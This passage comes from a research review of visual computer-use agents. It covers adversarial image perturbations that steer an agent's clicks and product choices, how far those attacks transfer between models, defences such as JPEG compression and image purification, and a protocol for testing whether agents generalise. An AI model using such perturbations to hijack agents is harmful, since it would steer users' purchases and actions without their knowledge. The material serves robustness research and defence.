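When the model's output was sampled more randomly, the 100% rate for new screens and requests fell to between 75% and 90%. The new screens were also fairly similar to the old ones, with the same wallpaper but the icons moved, or the same post at the top of a social media feed but different posts below it.

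The patch did not control the fourth model, Llama-3.2-90B-Vision, although it controlled an instruction-tuned version of the same model. It also controlled a smaller base model that it was made for, so this failure doesn't show that base models are safer. Counting only complete programs as successes may hide a partial effect. One program was 33 tokens long, so if a patch gave each token a 90% chance, the whole program would appear only about 3% of the time. Aichberger and colleagues found that the patch made the program slightly more likely in the fourth model.

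These were general Llama models, and the study didn't compare them with versions fine-tuned on interface data.

### Steering the choice of a product

In Seip and Hein's shop, an agent had to choose one of five products that all fitted the request. They altered 40 product pictures, one at a time, and counted how often the agent chose the product with the altered picture. They averaged the shop results over five system prompts, only one of which they had used to create the attack. They also tried the attack on a booking site with eight listings.

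| Model | Shop, original | Shop, altered | Booking site, original | Booking site, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 20.3% | 88.7% | 8.8% | 89.4% |
| GLM-4.6V | 22.9% | 79.3% | 9.8% | 25.5% |
| Kimi-VL | 19.0% | 97.7% | 13.9% | 54.1% |
| EvoCUA-8B | 20.8% | 69.1% | 12.4% | 33.0% |
| Average | 20.7% | 83.7% | 11.2% | 50.5% |

The attack concentrates the model's attention, the weights that determine how much each part of the input affects the output, on the altered picture rather than aiming at particular coordinates. This probably helps it work with new positions in the grid and new competing products. Rewording the user's request changed the results by only about one point.

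EvoCUA, which its developers fine-tuned specifically for computer use, was the least affected model in the shop. This is only weak evidence that such training protects an agent, because the other three models had also trained on some interface data and the study doesn't compare EvoCUA with its own base model. EvoCUA and GLM-4.6V both reason before they answer, and both were less affected than the two models that don't. On the unaltered pages, EvoCUA's choices followed its attention least closely and Kimi-VL's most closely, which could explain why EvoCUA was the least affected and Kimi-VL the most. But GLM-4.6V was less affected than Qwen3-VL even though its choices followed its attention more closely.

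Seip and Hein tested pictures made for a base model on four fine-tuned versions, though they don't describe any of these as interface agents. Results for three of the four were within 2.6 points of those for the original model. The fourth, NVIDIA's Cosmos-Reason2, was harder to mislead. In one comparison it was misled 57.8% of the time, against 94.4% for the original Qwen3-VL, and in another 35.0%, against 80.8%. Fine-tuning can therefore weaken an attack made for the base model, but an attacker with the fine-tuned weights could compute a new one.

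The attack didn't carry over to closed models. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite chose a product about 25% of the time when the product's image had been altered to mislead three open models, compared with 21–24% with the original image. GPT-5.4-nano chose the product slightly less often with the altered image than with the original.

### Useful patterns or blind spots

Whether these failures are shortcuts depends on what the perturbation exploits. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that it exploits patterns that really do predict the right answer. For images *x* with two possible labels, *y* = +1 or −1, a pattern *f* is useful if it tends to agree with the label:

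E[*y* · *f*(*x*)] > 0

It is robust if it still agrees after the worst allowed change:

E[min *y* · *f*(*x* + δ)] > 0

Ordinary training rewards a model for using patterns that improve accuracy, even when an attacker can reverse those patterns with an image change too faint for people to see.

Ilyas and colleagues altered small photos from ten classes so that a standard model put each one in the wrong class. For example, the model might classify an altered photo of a dog as a cat, though a person would still see a dog. They labelled that photo "cat", trained a new model on photos relabelled this way, and tested it on ordinary photos. The new model got 63.3% right when the wrong classes had been picked at random. It still got 43.7% right when every photo of a given class had been given the same wrong label, even though the visible content then pointed to the wrong answer. Guessing would get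 10% right, and a model trained in the ordinary way got 95.3%. The new model must have learned something from the alterations that also helps it recognize cats in ordinary photos.

The main reply came from Preetum Nakkiran, who built adversarial images from which a new model learns almost nothing. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated both experiments in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*. Training on the usual kind of adversarial image gave accuracies of 62.0% and 33.4% on ordinary photos, while training on Nakkiran's kind gave 11.3% and 7.8%. Crawford and colleagues call Nakkiran's kind "adversarial bugs", meaning blind spots of one trained model. Ilyas and colleagues accept that such images exist, and claim only that useful but fragile patterns are enough to make a model vulnerable.

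Each explanation seems to be right for some attacks. In a standard image classifier, Crawford and colleagues found that about 64% of successful attacks at 1/255 barely affected copies of the model trained from other random seeds, which suggests blind spots. At 8/255, only 0.2% of successful attacks had so little effect on the copies. The philosophical essay *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) questions whether the patterns are beyond human understanding, since people asked to guess a machine's label for such images did better than chance on most of them.

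Like a shortcut, a useful but fragile pattern gives right answers for what a person would call the wrong reasons. But it keeps working on ordinary new images, and may fail only when an attacker alters the image. A blind spot isn't a shortcut, because it never helped the model get anything right.

The three studies of visual agents don't show which explanation applies. Their bounds of 8/255 or more would suggest useful patterns if screenshots behaved like tiny photos, but that is a big assumption. The attacks' failure to carry over to unseen models suggests the opposite, but those models differ by much more than a random seed. A more direct test would adapt Ilyas and colleagues' method. Researchers would alter screenshots so that an agent clicks the wrong element, label that element as correct, and train a new agent on the altered screenshots to see whether it can find targets on ordinary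 screens.

### Computed changes and new layouts

An agent can be immune to computed image changes and still fail on a new layout. For example, if an agent always clicks the lower right corner, no change to the pixels can move its click. Its worst-case accuracy under these changes equals its ordinary accuracy, but it will miss a button placed anywhere else.

Conversely, an agent might find the "Confirm" button by its label in every layout and still be vulnerable to a perturbation that makes it misread the label. Testing it on a hundred redesigns wouldn't reveal this, because none of them would contain the rare pattern that causes the error.

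Most of the models Seip and Hein tested favoured the first product in the grid on unaltered pages, which looks like a position bias. Kimi-VL favoured it so strongly that writing "Choose this product" on another picture had little effect. The computed change still made Kimi-VL choose the altered product wherever it appeared, so the attack evidently didn't depend on the bias.

The size of a pixel change is also a poor predictor of the harm it does. Zooming a page out to 70% alters many colour values by far more than 16 levels, yet it lowered the scores of Wang and colleagues' models by only 3 to 8 points. Zhao and colleagues attacked different models, so the comparison is rough. Testing the same base models and their fine-tuned versions for both kinds of failure would show whether the two tend to occur together.

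### Defences and their costs

Image compression can remove much of a computed change's effect. Under Seip and Hein's main prompt, saving their pictures as JPEGs at 75% quality cut the average selection rate from 87.2% to 22.6%, which is close to chance. The rate rose to 41.3% when they accounted for the compression in computing the change.

Lin and colleagues tested a stronger form of cleaning, which adds noise to the screenshot and then removes it with an image-generating model, on an agent built on Qwen3-VL-8B. The agent chose the right product 85.0% of the time against an attacker who knew the model but not the defence and could make visible changes of up to 64/255. Simpler methods such as JPEG compression reached at most 40.0% when they lowered accuracy on clean pages by the same amount, 3 points. But when the team first shrank images to the small fixed size that such cleaning methods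 usually use, accuracy on questions about text in photos fell by 35.7 points. Shrinking screenshots could cause a similar drop for an agent that has to read small labels.

Adversarial training means including attacks in the training data. Seip and Hein recommend it as a defense against computed image changes but didn't test it. The available tests on visual agents used visible attacks. In *Hijacking JARVIS* (2025), Qwen2.5-VL-7B completed 32.3% of ordinary phone tasks before fine-tuning, 49.5% after ordinary fine-tuning and 50.8% after fine-tuning that included misleading text and images. Attacks lowered the last version's success rate by less than the ordinary fine-tuned version's, but it still fell 20.8 points to 30%. The extra robustness didn't appear to lower success on ordinary tasks, which agrees with what Gan and colleagues found when they trained agents with disturbances. Neither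 result shows whether training an agent against changes that a person can't see would lower its success on ordinary tasks.

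## How to test whether a visual agent generalises

The main experiments on brittle visual agents change different things, so each leaves a different explanation open when an agent fails.

| Experiment | What stays the same | What changes | Compares a fine-tuned agent with its base model? | Main confound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GUI-Perturbed (Wang and colleagues) | Target and instruction | Zoom, style or text size | Yes | Zooming out also shrinks the target |
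| Agent-ScanKit (Cheng and colleagues) | Instruction | Target erased, or screen cropped | No | Surroundings reveal where the target was |
| TimeWarp (Ishmam and Marino) | Goal and content | Website design | Yes, for agents that read text | Some designs add steps and clutter |
| AnyAppBench (Tran and colleagues) | Goal and condition for success | App | Only through related models | New apps may be harder |
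| AndroidWorld-Generalization (Gu and colleagues) | Test phone and scoring | Details, kind of task or app | Before and after reinforcement learning | Each test has different tasks |
| WebPageBench (Emelyanov and colleagues) | Request and condition for success | One control | No | A new control can need different actions |
| LatentGUIWorld (Lu and colleagues) | Instruction | How objects respond to the mouse | Only for an agent that practised on the test controls | View and sensitivity change together |
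| RealGUINoise (Wu and colleagues) | Task and step limit | Banners, delays and other disturbances | No | Getting past a disturbance uses up steps |
| Pop-up attacks (Zhang and colleagues) | Task | Misleading pop-ups | No | One stuck agent adds many clicks |
| Altered product pictures (Seip and Hein) | Shop and products | Pixels in one picture | No | Models differ in maker and training |

Of these, only TimeWarp trains a model on one design and then compares it with its untrained version on the same goals in other designs. Gu and colleagues also test an agent before and after training, but the tasks in their familiar apps differ from those in their unfamiliar apps.

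### Held-out tasks, websites and apps

Tests on unfamiliar interfaces are older than these experiments. *Mind2Web* (2023), the collection of web tasks that supplied the pages for GUI-Perturbed, used 1,009 tasks for training and held three sets back:

- 252 new tasks on websites that also appear in the training data
- 177 tasks on new websites in familiar domains
- 912 tasks from two whole domains, Information and Service, that are absent from the training data

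Mind2Web's original tests used page code rather than screenshots. *GPT-4V(ision) is a Generalist Web Agent, if Grounded* (2024) matched each page with its screenshot, so visual agents could take the same tests. AndroidControl (2024) extended the approach to phones, with separate test sets for unseen tasks, apps and categories of app. *Learning to Learn from Multimodal Experience* (May 2026) still used Mind2Web's three test sets.

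A held-out task may closely resemble a training task. *AdaptAgent* (2024) compared Mind2Web's training tasks with its new tasks on familiar websites and found highly similar pairs. It used Jaccard similarity, the number of distinct words two instructions share divided by the number of distinct words that appear in either. "Book a flight to Boston" and "Book a flight to Denver" share four of six words, a similarity of 0.67. The study then rebuilt the test set from the tasks least like any other on the same website.

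Whether a test set is unseen also depends on the agent being tested. *ScribeAgent* (2024) trained its agent on other web data, so all of Mind2Web was new to it, and it scored about the same on all three sets. If the three sets are about equally hard for an agent with no Mind2Web training, then an agent trained on Mind2Web is less likely to be doing worse on the new websites because they are harder.

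Mind2Web also counts only the recorded element as correct. ScribeAgent was marked wrong for clicking a different element that did the same thing, such as a second "next page" button. An agent trained on Mind2Web could learn which of the two is usually the recorded one, and its score would then overstate how well it can use the website.

In a held-out test, a new website usually comes with new tasks. Most of the newer designs keep the goal and change only the interface, so researchers can compare results task by task. But they often test finished agents whose training data is unknown, whereas a held-out split at least lets them control the data in one stage of training. TimeWarp changes only the interface and also controls the data in one stage of training.

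Ishmam and Marino considered two easier sources of changed websites. The live web changes slowly, and the correct answers can change along with the design. Old pages saved by the Internet Archive don't change, but an agent that follows a link to an unsaved page gets an error. Rebuilding the sites avoids these problems, but each site took roughly six times as much work as one in an ordinary benchmark, which is partly why TimeWarp has only three.

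### Isolating the effect of fine-tuning

A fine-tuned agent may do worse on a new design because of its training or because the design is harder. To separate the two, researchers can subtract the base model's loss from the fine-tuned model's loss:

added loss = (*F*₁ − *F*₂) − (*B*₁ − *B*₂)

*F* is the fine-tuned model's success rate, *B* is the base model's, and the numbers stand for the familiar and the new design. This calculation is called a difference in differences. Here it is for Qwen-3 4B in TimeWarp.

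| Model | Design 1 | Design 5 | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 22.0% | 18.8% | 3.2 |
| Trained on design 1 | 23.0% | 9.7% | 13.3 |

Training on design 1 added 10.1 points to the loss. Each score comes from 309 runs. If the runs were independent, the standard error of this increase would be about 4.4 points, so the true increase could plausibly be from 1.5 to 19 points.

The same calculation for the other designs gives an added loss of 0.3 points on design 2, 3.9 on design 3, 6.5 on design 4 and 11.1 on design 6. These figures fit Ishmam and Marino's argument that failures grow with the amount of change, at least for the first five designs, which run from oldest to newest. The figures aren't independent of each other, though, because they all use the same two scores on design 1.

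The same calculation can be done in reverse for the model trained on design 5, which scored 20.1% on that design and 13.6% on design 1, a loss of 6.5 points. The untrained model scored 3.2 points higher on design 1 than on design 5, so training lowered performance on design 1 relative to design 5 by 9.7 points.

When two copies of a model have each been trained on a different design and tested on both, researchers no longer need the base model. They can compare the copies' average score on the designs they trained on with their average score on each other's designs. Each design counts once as familiar and once as new, so any difference in difficulty between the designs cancels out. These are the results for TimeWarp's three text models.

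| Model | Design it trained on | The other design | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 4B | 21.6% | 11.7% | 9.9 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 16.4% | 10.4% | 6.0 |
| Qwen-3 4B Thinking | 16.5% | 12.3% | 4.2 |

Each difference has a standard error of about two points, less than half that of the base-model comparison. All three models did better on the design they had trained on, though the Thinking model's result is borderline. This method also separates learning tied to one design from general damage, such as the Thinking model's lower scores even on its training design.

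These agents read accessibility trees. For agents that read screenshots, the nearest equivalent is the zoom test in GUI-Perturbed. On direct instructions, the added loss for UI-TARS-1.5 was 6.2 − 3.3 = 2.9 points, with a standard error of about 1.8. In the retraining experiment, the zoom caused a slightly smaller loss for UI-TARS, which would reduce the added loss to 2.3 points.

The added loss for UI-TARS on relational instructions was only 0.5 points. For GTA1, it was 0.3 points on direct instructions and 3.0 on relational ones. All four figures show an added loss, but they are small, and the two agents share a base model, so a chance result for that model would affect both.

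The experiments also differ in what causes the added loss. In TimeWarp it comes from training on recordings of one design, whereas in GUI-Perturbed it comes from everything that separates UI-TARS from its base model, including far more varied data and a different output format. A small added loss in GUI-Perturbed therefore doesn't rule out a larger one after narrow training. Repeating the TimeWarp experiment with a visual model would test this more directly.

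### Points, percentages and low scores

Different ways of expressing a loss can rank the same agents differently. These results are for the AndroidWorld tasks in AnyAppBench.

| | Gemini-3.1-Pro | UI Voyager-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Success in original apps | 81.1% | 53.9% |
| Success in new apps | 52.1% | 28.6% |
| Points lost | 29.0 | 25.3 |
| Share of successes lost | 36% | 47% |
| Failures multiplied by | 2.5 | 1.5 |

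Gemini looks more brittle by points lost and by growth in failures, while UI Voyager looks more brittle by the share of successes lost. Points lost show how many more tasks out of 100 will fail after the switch, which matters most to someone deciding whether to use the agent. The share of successes lost is better suited to studying shortcuts because it shows how much of an agent's skill carried over. Readers can calculate all three measures if a paper reports both success rates, but not if it reports only the loss.

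None of the measures works well when an agent starts with a very low score. On AnyAppBench's newly written tasks, UI Voyager fell from 23.2% to 19.1%. The 4.1-point drop makes it look much more robust than it does on the AndroidWorld tasks, but its low starting score left less room to fall. The few tasks a weak agent completes are also likely to be the easiest, with short routes and controls that are standard in most apps, so they are the least likely to expose a shortcut.

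Low scores can also distort the comparison with a base model. Untrained Llama completed almost no tasks on design 1 or design 5, so its scores don't show whether design 5 is harder. The two-way comparison therefore gives a better estimate of how much training on design 1 added to Llama's loss on design 5 (6.0 points) than subtracting the untrained model's loss does (11.4 points).

Percentage drops can mislead when an agent rarely succeeds. An agent that goes from two successes in 100 tasks to one has lost 50% of its score because of a single task. Where agents can guess, as with LatentGUIWorld's ten icons, scores also level off near chance.

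Researchers can avoid very low scores by choosing tasks the agent often completes on the original interface, but they then need to rerun those tasks on that interface to get a baseline for measuring the loss. Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of passing each of 100 tasks. It passes about 50 on the first run. If the researchers keep those 50 and rerun them without changing anything, the agent will fail about 25, which looks like a 50% loss compared with the first run.

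### A test protocol

A developer or researcher could combine the strengths of these designs in seven steps.

1. Record what the agent trained on. List the apps, designs and kinds of task in each stage of training, with version numbers, because an update can turn a familiar app into a new one. Without this record, an interface may be called novel when the agent has seen it many times. The base model's own data is usually unknown, but researchers can get around this by fine-tuning their own copy on known screens and testing it alongside the base model.

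2. Confirm that people can do the changed task, using the same actions and step limit as the agent. This rules out broken and impossible tasks. Different people should try the original and changed versions, since anyone who has already done a task may remember the answer. Timing them gives a rough measure of whether the new interface is harder. For tests of single clicks, a reviewer can check the pictures instead. Wang and colleagues kept a step only if the target was correctly marked and the instruction unambiguous in all four versions of the page.

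3. Pair the tests. Each pair should have the same goal, data, starting state and condition for success, and the base model should attempt the same pairs. A difference in the tasks then can't explain the result. The report should count changes in both directions, so that others can apply McNemar's test.

4. Repeat the runs on the original interface. This shows how many results change when nothing else does. Suppose an agent always passes 60% of the tasks, always fails 20% and passes the remaining 20% half the time. Two identical runs will disagree on about 10% of the tasks. If 15% of results flip after a redesign, the redesign accounts for roughly a third of the flips, not all of them. Repeats also show whether an average loss is stable. In five of AnyAppBench's categories, the gap between original and new apps was 15.6, 15.3 and 18.6 points in three successive runs.

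5. Vary one thing at a time. For zoom, this means one version that moves the target without shrinking it, one that shrinks it in place, and one that does both. If moving the target costs 1 point, shrinking it costs 4, and doing both costs 5, small targets are the main problem. The test should also record where each wrong click lands. Full redesigns still belong in the test, since two changes may do more harm together than the sum of their separate effects.

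6. Report average and worst results separately. An average can hide an interface on which the agent nearly always fails. Gemini averaged 52.1% on the AndroidWorld tasks in new apps, but its success rates had a standard deviation of 28.8 points from app to app. The lowest score needs a second set of runs, because some app will always come last. An agent with a true success rate of 50% in each of 41 apps, tested 30 times in each, would still score only about 30% in its worst app. Even a confirmed low score shows only the worst interface in the test. Worst-case accuracy under attack requires a deliberate search for failures.

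7. Keep some interfaces unpublished. Once a test is public, developers can train on it, as UI-Voyager's did with AndroidWorld. A score that rises on the public interfaces but not on the private ones suggests that an agent has learned the test. For this to work, the organisers have to divide the interfaces at random, or the private ones may simply be harder. Outsiders can't check results on private interfaces, but the organisers can publish each private set when they replace it with a new one.
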